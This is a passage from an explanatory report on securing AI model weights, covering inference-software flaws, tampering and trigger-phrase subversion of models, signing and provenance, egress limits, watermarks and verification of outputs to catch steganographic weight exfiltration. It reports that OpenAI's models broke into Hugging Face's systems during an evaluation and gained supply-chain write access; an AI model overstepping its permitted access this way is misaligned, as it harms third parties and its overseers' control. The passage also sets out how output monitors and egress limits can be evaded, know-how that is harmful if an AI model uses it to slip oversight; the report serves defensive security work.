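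Relay services also have many more customers than separate accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organization and does not let customers create additional organizations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organization. A relay with thousands of customers therefore has to make some of them share a cache, unless the provider divides caches more finely.

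OpenAI now recommends that businesses assign each of their own customers a separate cache key, partly to stop one customer from learning about another's text. Sun and colleagues tested this with a relay that derived the key from the customer's identity. Customers with separate keys shared a cache in none of three trials, compared with all three when they had the same key. The relay has to set the key itself, because customers who choose their own could pick the same one. This small test supports the method, but at the time OpenAI described the key as a way to group requests rather than as a security boundary.

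### Security flaws in inference software

An inference program needs readable weights to answer questions. If a flaw lets an outsider run code inside the program, it can therefore endanger the running replica, any weight cache the program can read and the KV caches of current users. Security advisories usually describe the effect on the server without mentioning the model, so they can look less relevant to weight security than they are.

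One of the most serious recent flaws affected vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an image-handling error that could help an outsider run code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates the advisory to February 2 and adds that vLLM requires no authentication by default. The flaw concerned models that accept images or video, so text-only services were less exposed.

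vLLM also needed several fixes to the way it loads models. Some models come with their own program code, and an operator can tell vLLM not to run it. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes a flaw that let such code run at start-up without checking this setting. After vLLM's developers fixed that, they had to fix two components that overrode an operator's explicit refusal, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) covers a further loading flaw that applied only when Python ran in an optimized mode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* concerns unsafe processing of data from users. The loading flaws matter most to companies that host models from many outside developers. A laboratory that serves only its own models, from storage it controls, is much less exposed to them.

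NVIDIA has also fixed a series of flaws in its Triton Inference Server. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two from August 2025 that could leak information. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server and NVIDIA DALI* (2026) lists another group, from April, that could crash the server or, in one case, expose information. In May, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that could let an outsider bypass authentication. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) lists information disclosure, tampering and code execution among the possible results, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

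| Component | What the flaw could allow | Copies at risk | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, images and video | Running code on the server | Running replica, readable weight caches, KV caches | 0.14.1 | NVD |
| vLLM, code supplied with models | Running code at start-up | Weights the server can read | 0.14.0 | Debian |
| vLLM, ignored refusal of such code | Running code despite the operator's setting | Weights the server can read | 0.18.0 | NVD |
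| vLLM, activation functions | Running code in one configuration | Weights the server can read | 0.22.0 | NVD |
| vLLM, processing of user data | Crashes, possibly running code | Running replica and KV caches | 0.11.1 | OSV |
| Triton, memory reads (2025) | Information leaks | Possibly parts of what is in the server's memory | 25.07 | AhnLab |
| Triton, authentication (2026) | Disclosure, tampering, running code | Running replica, readable weight caches, users' data | 26.03 | MITRE |

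heise online's *AI Tools* reported no indications of attacks on the Triton flaws from April. The descriptions of the flaws in the table contain no reports of exploitation either. That is only weak reassurance, because advisories often appear together with the fix, before anyone has had much time to look for past attacks.

Operators usually have to update their server software more than once. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed new Triton flaws in versions up to 26.06, so an operator who had installed 26.03 to fix the authentication flaw needed to update again. A provider with hundreds of replicas has to replace the software on all of them, and each replica has to reload the weights when it restarts. Fast loading therefore helps security by making frequent updates less disruptive.

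### Isolation between customers

Hosting companies often run several customers' models on one machine and keep them apart with containers, which are separate environments that share the machine's operating system. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a serious flaw in version 1.17.8 of its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. Wiz, which found the flaw, warned that a malicious container could take control of the whole machine and reach other customers' data and models. Until an operator installed the update, separate cache directories and read-only files offered little protection, because whoever controls the machine can override them.

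Virtual machines provide a stronger barrier because each has its own operating system, and dedicated hardware goes further by giving each customer separate machines. The cost depends mainly on how busy the model is. CrossPool notes that a few popular models receive most requests while many others sit nearly idle. Dedicating a machine to a rarely used model wastes expensive GPUs, but stopping the model between requests makes the next user wait about a minute, according to measurements by Kim and colleagues. A shared memory pool such as CAIRN's shortens that wait but adds another component that every customer has to trust.

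A leading laboratory's main models keep whole clusters busy, so it can reserve machines for them with little waste and keep other companies' programs off the servers that hold its most valuable weights. The laboratory's users still share each replica, and only the inference software keeps their conversations separate.

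## Tampering with model files and how it is detected

Stealing a model only requires reading a copy of its weights, while tampering with its behavior requires altering a copy, or the software or hardware that uses it, without anyone noticing before the model reaches users. The developer's chance of noticing depends on the kind of change and on whether a trustworthy record of the original exists.

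### What an altered model could do

Some changes are obvious. If someone overwrites much of a weights file with random numbers, the model will produce nonsense. A smaller change could make a model slightly worse, and an ordinary test might not reveal it. For a model that scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so a drop of one point could easily be luck. A developer who saved the original model's answers can compare them question by question. This is more sensitive, but it works only if the model gives the same answer each time it receives the same question.

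The harder case is the one that Banerjee and Aarne call subversion, in which the model behaves normally except in cases that the attacker has chosen. It might give bad advice about one company, for example, or write insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. If such cases make up a share *p* of requests, the chance that a test of *n* requests includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

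If tampering alters the answers to one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including an affected request. If the test finds no altered answers, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would give 300 altered answers daily.

Both calculations assume that the test requests resemble real ones. If the attacker chose a phrase that no test contains, more tests of the same kind will not help. The tester also has to recognize the altered answer as wrong. For example, if the model writes a program with a weak password check, the program can still pass every test of whether it runs.

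Comparing files avoids these problems. Any difference between two copies that should be identical is a reason to investigate, even if the model's answers seem normal.

### Weights, loading code and the software beneath

An attacker can also change a model's answers, or do other damage, without altering the weights.

| What someone alters | What could follow | What can reveal or limit it |
|---|---|---|
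| Weights in a checkpoint or model file | Different answers, always or only in chosen cases | Comparison with a trusted copy |
| Code that runs when a program loads the file | Anything the loading program has permission to do, such as copying or changing other models | A safer file format, scanning, and isolation during loading |
| Inference software, drivers or firmware | Different answers even though the model files are intact | Signed software and attestation of the machine |

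Firmware is the built-in software that controls a piece of hardware. An investigator who finds that the weights match the original has ruled out only the kind of tampering in the table's first row. A malicious model file can contain sound weights, since its purpose may be to take over the machine that loads it.

### Pickle, safetensors and code that runs on loading

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data, and PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has long relied on it for checkpoints. A pickle file contains the values of the saved objects and instructions for rebuilding those objects. The instructions can call functions, which lets pickle save almost any kind of object but also lets a file from an untrustworthy source run harmful code while a program is loading it.

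Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, which stores weights without executable instructions. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. A program loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers, so it doesn't run any code from the file.

Safetensors does not check whether a model's numbers have been changed, so an altered model loads just as the original does. It also stores only tables of numbers. A checkpoint contains other items, such as the run's settings and its position in the training data, and a developer who saves those with pickle brings back the risk that loading the file will run malicious code. Plain-text formats are safer for these items.

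PyTorch offers a compromise for people who still have pickle files, a setting called weights_only. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that the setting was supposed to restrict loading to simple data such as lists, dictionaries and tables of numbers. In 2025, an advisory showed that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery and notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*.

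BeyondMachines gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which reflects the possible damage rather than the likelihood of an attack. Docker Scout lists an estimated probability of exploitation of only about 0.2%. The flaw also exposed people who had followed PyTorch's advice, so a laboratory that keeps old pickle checkpoints needs to update the software that reads them as well as choose the right setting.

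Newer software has had similar problems with code that accompanies a model. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running models. They let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The flaws resemble those in vLLM, where components ignored an operator's refusal to run such code.

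In November 2026, the security company JFrog found malware in model listings on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

Safetensors is the better format for weights, but a developer still has to decide how to handle the other files in a model's folder. A cautious developer opens an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no credentials or other models.

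### The ByteDance intern

In the best-known case of someone interfering with a large company's AI training, ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The company confirmed the dismissal in a public statement that October. Chen writes in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on advertising technology and that ByteDance reported the matter to the intern's university and to industry associations.

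Much larger claims had spread on Chinese social media by then. Some posts alleged that the intern, angry over the allocation of resources, had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. Others described a trainee who inserted code, altered parameters and then sat in meetings about the damage pretending to know nothing. ByteDance called the figures for GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated" and said its large language models, commercial projects and online business were unaffected. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) presents $10 million in damage as a fact in its headline, but the article attributes that figure to the posts.

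The posts were unverified, and ByteDance had an obvious interest in downplaying the incident. The company did confirm that an insider deliberately interfered with training. It did not describe the method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intern changed stored checkpoints, the training code or something else.

ByteDance's machine learning team may have had trouble finding the cause of the disruption, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian cited in Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*. ByteRobust's database of code changes would help with this kind of investigation, although ByteDance does not present it as a response to the intern.

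### Firmware and memory beneath the model

Weights that are correct on disk pass through many components before the model produces an answer. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on these components, which include firmware, memory controllers and the small processors that manage a server. Eclypsium warned that "a subtle runtime change could bias the model" toward behavior such as choosing an unsafe software component or writing code with a particular weakness. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

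This warning describes a hypothetical attack. It also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, which announced a product that monitors the integrity of AI servers, firmware and GPUs (Eclypsium, 2025). The basic point still holds, because whoever controls a server's operating system or drivers can interfere with whatever runs on it. It is much less certain that an attacker could use this control to steer a large model toward one subtle kind of mistake without causing other, noticeable errors.

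The evidence on GPU memory is firmer because researchers have demonstrated tampering there. Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells can flip bits stored in neighbouring cells. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on an NVIDIA GPU, with up to eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card. In the test, one program altered another user's model on a shared GPU, and a single flipped bit reduced the model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

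One bit can do this much damage because of the way computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number uses some bits for its digits and others for its exponent, the power of two that sets its scale. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes an ordinary weight by at most about 0.1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶, so that

0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

A weight that large can overwhelm everything else in its layer. The damage is severe but easy to notice, so the experiment is evidence that tampering can sabotage a model, but not that it can add hidden behaviour that would pass ordinary tests.

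NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits that the hardware uses to detect small errors and usually repair them. Lin and colleagues found that ECC reduced the risk but could slow inference on the A6000 by up to 10%. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chip use it automatically.

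The 2025 advice is no longer enough for some older cards. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that in 2026 Toronto researchers overcame ECC on four workstation GPUs, including the A6000. Both the 2025 and 2026 findings concern GPUs with GDDR6 memory, whereas the data-centre GPUs that train the largest models generally use a different type. The 2025 test also depended on two users sharing one GPU, so a laboratory that reserves whole machines for its own models is much less exposed than a cloud company that rents one card to several customers.

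Changes to the weights in GPU memory do not alter the files on disk, so an operator who checked only the files would find nothing wrong. Reloading the model from those files would remove the fault.

### How Hugging Face checked its models and software

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Companies worldwide download models and software from Hugging Face, so the company had to find out whether the intrusion had altered any of them.

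Hugging Face published its first findings on July 16, a few days after detecting the intrusion. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said that its published software packages and its container images, the ready-made bundles from which its servers start programs, were "verified clean".

On July 27, Hugging Face followed with a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The report confirmed that the intruder had gained write access to the software supply chain, according to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company therefore checked its source code for unauthorized changes, including new branches and changes to its automated build steps, and found none. The published packages and container images matched their expected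 checksums.

Comparing digests provides good evidence because it would reveal any change, however small, provided the expected values were stored where the intruder could not alter them. Reviewing the source code similarly depends on an intact history of changes.

The July 16 notice makes a weaker claim about the models than about the software, because finding no evidence of tampering does not verify that every file is correct. Verifying every file would be difficult for a public model site because users upload new versions all the time. A changed file is usually legitimate, and the site cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the uploader intended the change. If the uploaders had signed their models with their own keys, anyone could have checked the files without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

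At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had confirmed the findings. Hugging Face was working with outside specialists, but the published account still came from Hugging Face itself.

### Hashing, signing and checking a model

Hugging Face could make its comparison because expected values for the software already existed. A developer can record expected values for weights while saving them.

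The first step in detecting tampering is to compute a hash of every shard, such as the SHA-256 checksum that workers compared in INTELLECT-2. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 value.

Hashing a large checkpoint takes little time if the machines share the work. A processor core that hashes 1 GB per second would need almost four hours for a 14 TB checkpoint. If 8,960 processes split the checkpoint, as in ByteDance's largest published test, each would hash about 1.6 GB in less than two seconds. The safest time to compute the hash is while the shard is still in the training machine's main memory, because a hash computed later from the stored file wouldn't reveal changes made on the way to storage.

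Next, the developer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This one signature protects the whole checkpoint, and checking the files against the list also reveals missing, added or swapped shards. For a checkpoint of 27,000 files, the list takes up only a few megabytes. It should include the settings, metadata and any program code, because these also affect what happens when the model is loaded. If the list also records the model's version and training step, the loading software can reject a genuine checkpoint that is out of date.

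If the training job holds the private key, anyone who takes over the job can sign altered weights. A separate signing service that accepts requests only from approved jobs is safer. The service has to sign weights without a person approving each request, since a reinforcement learning run can produce new weights every few minutes.

The third step, verification, has to come before loading, because some files can run harmful code as they load. The software checks the signature with a public key it already trusts, hashes the files and compares the results with the list. If anything differs, it should not load the model.

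Resharding makes this check slower, because a process that needs only a few rows from a file would have to read the whole file to compute its hash. Developers can avoid the extra reading by hashing files in smaller blocks, so that each process checks only the blocks it uses. Fast transfers between GPUs need their own check, because they bypass the disk where a server would normally verify the file.

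When a developer converts 32-bit master weights to 16-bit or 4-bit weights for serving, every file changes, so the checkpoint's signature can't be used to verify the new files. The conversion job therefore has to verify its input, sign its output and record which input the output came from. Provenance records show where a file came from and which data, code and earlier files went into it. A developer who discovers a bad checkpoint can use them to find every model derived from it.

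The last step is to keep the signatures in a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. In a simple version, each new value *h*ₙ is the hash of the previous value together with the new entry:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an old log entry changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a recent hash can detect the change. Larger logs arrange the hashes in a tree. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries then takes only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

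A log also helps if someone steals the private key. The thief can create valid signatures, but if the loading software accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the developer can find the ones it never made. Public logs reveal when a developer signs something, which the developer may want to keep secret before a release. It could run a private log instead and regularly give the latest hash to an outside auditor.

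These checks can detect tampering only if someone runs them. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 package managers, the tools that download and install software components, would detect malicious code added by a simulated compromised server. Only Go and vcpkg verified every package by default, and only Go checked signatures by default. Another nine detected the change if the project included a lockfile, a list of exact versions that can also contain hashes. Pip, the standard installer for Python, required both a lockfile and extra steps.

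Ryan tested software rather than models, but most AI developers load their models with Python software. A company could verify its weights and still load them with an altered library.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The most developed public standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software, which works with models of any format and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal specification, which followed in June.

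OpenSSF's method matches the first two steps above. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes all of a model's files and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. The developer then signs the manifest with an ordinary key pair, its own certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

Sigstore links a signature to an identity, such as an account with a company's login system, so the developer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. The person checking the model specifies which identity should have signed it and which login provider should have confirmed that identity. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, which is why Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls them "transparent signatures".

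The most visible adopter of the standard is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and datasets, but describes the work there as an experiment in making signing easier for publishers. In July 2026, the host of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026) introduced model signing as something "needed in the industry", which suggests it may not yet have been routine.

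These examples concern finished models that companies publish. A laboratory could use the same software for its private checkpoints, with its own keys and no public log, but NVIDIA's practice doesn't show that laboratories do this. Consumers also have to check a producer's signature for it to protect them, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats producers and consumers of models separately.

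### Changes that a signature does not reveal

Google (2025) said signing is meant to let users verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since someone with the right key or identity signed them. If training was compromised, the developer signs a compromised model, and every later signature check succeeds.

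This is a serious limit because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main threat to integrity. The ByteDance case also began before there was a finished file to sign.

| When the alteration happens | Does the signature check reveal it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data or training code | No | Review and signed records of data and code |
| In the training machines' memory, before hashing | No | Repeating the calculation on other machines |
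| In storage or transfer, after signing | Yes | Comparison with another copy |
| During conversion to another format | No, if the job then signs the result | Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes |
| In the server's memory, after loading | No | ECC memory and repeated checks of the loaded weights |

Provenance records narrow the gap in the first row. If the developer signs a record of the data, code and starting checkpoint for each stage of training, an investigator can later compare those inputs with what the team meant to use. An insider who changed the code without approval would leave a mismatch. The records cannot show that the approved data was harmless, so someone still has to check it for poisoned examples.

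HiddenLayer, in its material on the standard, also asks whether signed models still need scanning. They do unless there is strong reason to trust the signer, because anyone can sign a malicious file with their own key. Scanning mainly finds dangerous code, so it is a poor substitute for provenance when the danger is in the weights themselves.

### Telling tampering from hardware errors

A failed hash check shows that a file has changed but not why. Disks, memory and network equipment occasionally corrupt data, and this causes a mismatch just as deliberate tampering does.

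The pattern of damage can suggest whether a file was corrupted by accident or altered deliberately. A failing component usually affects a few bits or one continuous block, often repeatedly on the same machine. Deliberate retraining is more likely to change many weights slightly. An attacker might also change the metadata to match the altered file, which a faulty disk would not do. None of these signs is conclusive, and a developer can check for them only by keeping the damaged file instead of overwriting it with a sound copy.

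The weights are supposed to change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. At the rate Google expected for Gemini, a 60-day run would also have roughly four to nine silent calculation errors, so a single deliberate change could easily be mistaken for another.

Engineers can repeat a suspicious step on different machines, but even sound hardware may not give identical results. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of a calculation matters. With 32-bit numbers,

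(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because the format has no room for the extra 1 beside such a large number. Thousands of GPUs may add their gradients in a slightly different order each time, and over many steps the small differences grow. Software can fix the order, often at some cost in speed. A developer that does so can compare hashes of the repeated step, while one that doesn't has to accept small differences, and a small deliberate change could be among them.

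Because hardware faults are frequent, staff may also blame every anomaly on a bad chip and miss tampering, much as Microsoft dismissed its scanner's alert about the link to its researchers' storage. A laboratory can reduce this risk by treating a failed check as a security matter until someone finds the faulty part. This is practical for stored files, where mismatches should be rare. Investigating every strange value in a training run would be much harder, so developers depend more on signed checkpoints from before the fault, which let them repeat that part of the run on other machines.

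## Limits on outbound data and encryption of weights

Signatures reveal changes to a model but don't prevent copying. To make theft harder, a developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, or encrypt the weights so that a copy is useless without the key.

### Large weights and small answers

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. An inference server has to send out answers all day but hardly ever needs to send out weights. The developer can therefore cap outgoing data at roughly what users need, and a full copy of the weights would take a long time to leave:

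minimum transfer time = data size ÷ permitted rate

If a server holds 2 TB of weights and may send out 20 GB a day, the minimum is

2,000 GB ÷ 20 GB per day = 100 days

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer before it ends. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this with a fixed chance *p* of detection each day. The chance of detection within *T* days is then

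1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each day, it has a 99.4% chance of doing so within 100 days. With the 0.1% daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, this falls to 9.5%. A strict limit with poor monitoring may therefore achieve less than a looser limit with close monitoring. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model leaves out the possibility that a more active intruder might be easier to detect.

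The cap on outbound data cannot be lower than the amount users legitimately receive, which depends heavily on the kind of service. Brown and colleagues estimated how much an average user receives per day.

| What the user receives in a day | Data |
|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.03 MB |
| The same text and one image | 1.5 MB |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.16 GB |

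The video service needs a cap about 38,500 times as high as the text service's. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send finished speech or video to users, so that the first group needs to send only text. They also mention a 2024 proposal by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to compress the answers, which would allow a lower cap.

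If 100 million users each receive 0.03 MB of text a day, the service sends out 3 TB a day, which is more than the size of the weights in the example above. A single cap high enough to allow that traffic would protect little, so the developer needs limits on individual servers as well as an alarm on the total.

Brown and colleagues also found that compression can shrink copied weights enough to weaken any limit based on their size. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin when setting a limit and not treat the calculated delay as guaranteed.

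### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced its first egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a possible theft, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere.

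The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls. It described their purpose more modestly, as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic gave no figures for the limits in either document, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a transfer would take or tell whether it has lowered them since 2025. However, Anthropic has good reason to keep the figures private, because publishing them would also help an intruder.

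Managing the exceptions is probably the hardest part of running such a system. Developers legitimately move whole models between data centres, to backup sites and to the cloud companies that serve them. Each approved route can carry far more data than the ordinary limit allows, so it needs its own checks on who started the transfer and where it is going. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its security controls as work still to be done.

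Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and tested how much working in them would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy isolated inference systems in the near future. It had not focused on the physical security that such environments would also need.

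Some copies of the weights are easier to isolate than others. An archive of old checkpoints can stay disconnected for months, but a public inference service has to exchange data with its users, so even a heavily isolated one needs a narrow, controlled connection.

### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves. The aim of the first was to make the weights harder to compress. Data with repeated patterns compresses well, so the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for similarity between the rows of each table of weights. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the covariance of rows *i* and *j*, a measure of how closely they vary together, the penalty is

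the sum of *C*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Training on 100 million tokens with this penalty made the weights 3–10% harder to compress. The researchers call this a modest gain, and the results were noisy. Even if a 10% gain carried over fully to transfer time, it would lengthen a 100-day transfer by only 10 days. A developer would also have to check that the extra training had not harmed the model.

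Another defence, similar to the method Pluralis tested, regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers. This is meant to make the right weights harder to locate and piece together. Brown and colleagues found that an adversary could undo the changes in their version, so a developer should not rely on it to keep weights secret.

The researchers thought the most promising defence was forensic watermarks, which show where a stolen copy came from. They encoded a 128-bit message, enough to identify a data centre or server and a time, as very small changes to many weights in one layer. An error-correcting code let them read the message even if some bits were damaged.

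Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU once the weights and data were loaded. The researchers then trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens, as someone adapting a stolen model might. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the researchers recovered the whole message without errors. This is good evidence that a watermark survives ordinary fine-tuning of this length, but they tested only one layer and did not test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately.

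A watermark is most useful when the stolen copy becomes public, as Mistral's did. It helps much less if the thief keeps the weights private, because the owner needs access to the stolen weights to read the mark. Giving copies different marks also complicates integrity checks, because their hashes differ. The developer has to sign each copy separately and can no longer expect all replicas to match.

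### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls an inference server might hide data in the answers it sends to users, a practice called steganography. An egress limit can slow this but not stop it, because the limit has to let answers through. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers.

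A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one using random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, input and seed, the software should pick the same tokens again. Small rounding differences between computations occasionally change the choice, but in the researchers' experiments they left only about 2% of tokens undetermined.

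In the proposed system, a server outside the inference machines logs each input, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the log and runs the answers through a trusted copy of the model. It scores each token by how likely an uncompromised server would have been to generate it, and the security team investigates answers with too many improbable tokens.

This also puts a ceiling on how much data anyone could hide without being flagged. If *k* different tokens would pass the check at some point in an answer, the choice among them can carry at most

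log₂ *k* bits

A token in an answer can hide no data if the check accepts only one choice for it, and at most one bit if the check accepts two. Without any check, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would allow 17 bits per token. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer could each be one of two choices, and the rest were fixed. The answer could then hide at most 10 bits, compared with 8,500 without the check.

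The measured limit on hidden data is somewhat higher because a practical detector lets more tokens pass. The researchers tested four open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 500 real user prompts. For the largest, they estimated that the hidden data would be less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. In their example, this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the stolen model might have lost much of its value.

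The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. If these rates apply to individual tokens, a normal 500-token answer would contain an average of five false alarms at 1%, but only one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. A security team would need to know which rate is right before deciding how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation.

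Verifying answers takes less computation than producing them. The verification server already has the complete text, so it can process all the tokens at once, while the inference server had to produce them one after another. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes checking short texts about three to five times as efficient as generating them. The server also needs to check only a sample. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them contained hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch an average of 1,000 of them. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly would require less trust, but the researchers report that these proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation.

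The proposal depends on several strong assumptions:

- The intruder has not compromised the verification server or altered the log.
- Nobody can predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Every outgoing answer corresponds to a recorded request.
- The intruder has no physical access and no other channel out, such as the timing of messages.

The first assumption is weak if the same administrators or credentials control both the inference servers and the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using separate software for verification, possibly on nearly isolated machines. This is practical because the verification server doesn't have to respond quickly. They also note that the check detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving unless the developer holds answers back until they pass. Their tests covered ordinary text generation but not speculative decoding,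 a common method in which a smaller model drafts text to speed up a larger one.

In October 2026, Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors worked, reported that it had built a prototype of this idea. The prototype runs on live inference traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the token traffic between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not published the prototype's error rates or the share of answers it checks. The check could also reveal altered weights, as the validator in INTELLECT-2 could.

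### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data with a key, and only someone with the right key can restore it. Weights need different protection depending on whether they are in storage, moving between machines or in use.

Encryption at rest protects files on disks and in backups. Storage services commonly encrypt each file with its own data key, then encrypt that key with a master key held by a separate key service. Someone who obtains a discarded disk can't read the files on it, but someone with a stolen login can still open them.

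Encryption at rest can also help with forgotten copies. If a developer encrypts a checkpoint with a key unique to that checkpoint and later destroys every copy of the key, all the encrypted backups become unreadable at once, including those at other sites. Any decrypted copies remain readable, and the developer must be certain that it will never need the checkpoint again.

Encryption in transit protects weights as they travel over a network. The sender encrypts the weights and the receiver decrypts them, so someone who taps the cable sees only scrambled data. Transfers between data centres commonly use this encryption. Inside a training cluster, where GPUs exchange shards constantly, developers have a stronger incentive to avoid any delay that encryption adds.

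A monitoring system that cannot decrypt outgoing traffic may not detect weights in it. An egress limit still works because it counts bytes without reading them.

Weights are harder to protect while in use because a chip normally needs them unencrypted to calculate with them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. In confidential computing, the chip instead decrypts the weights inside a protected environment that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

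### How confidential computing releases a key

A developer may want to run its model on a cloud company's server without trusting the company's staff with the weights. It can send the server encrypted files and keep the key in its own key service. The server must then prove what software it is running before it gets the key.

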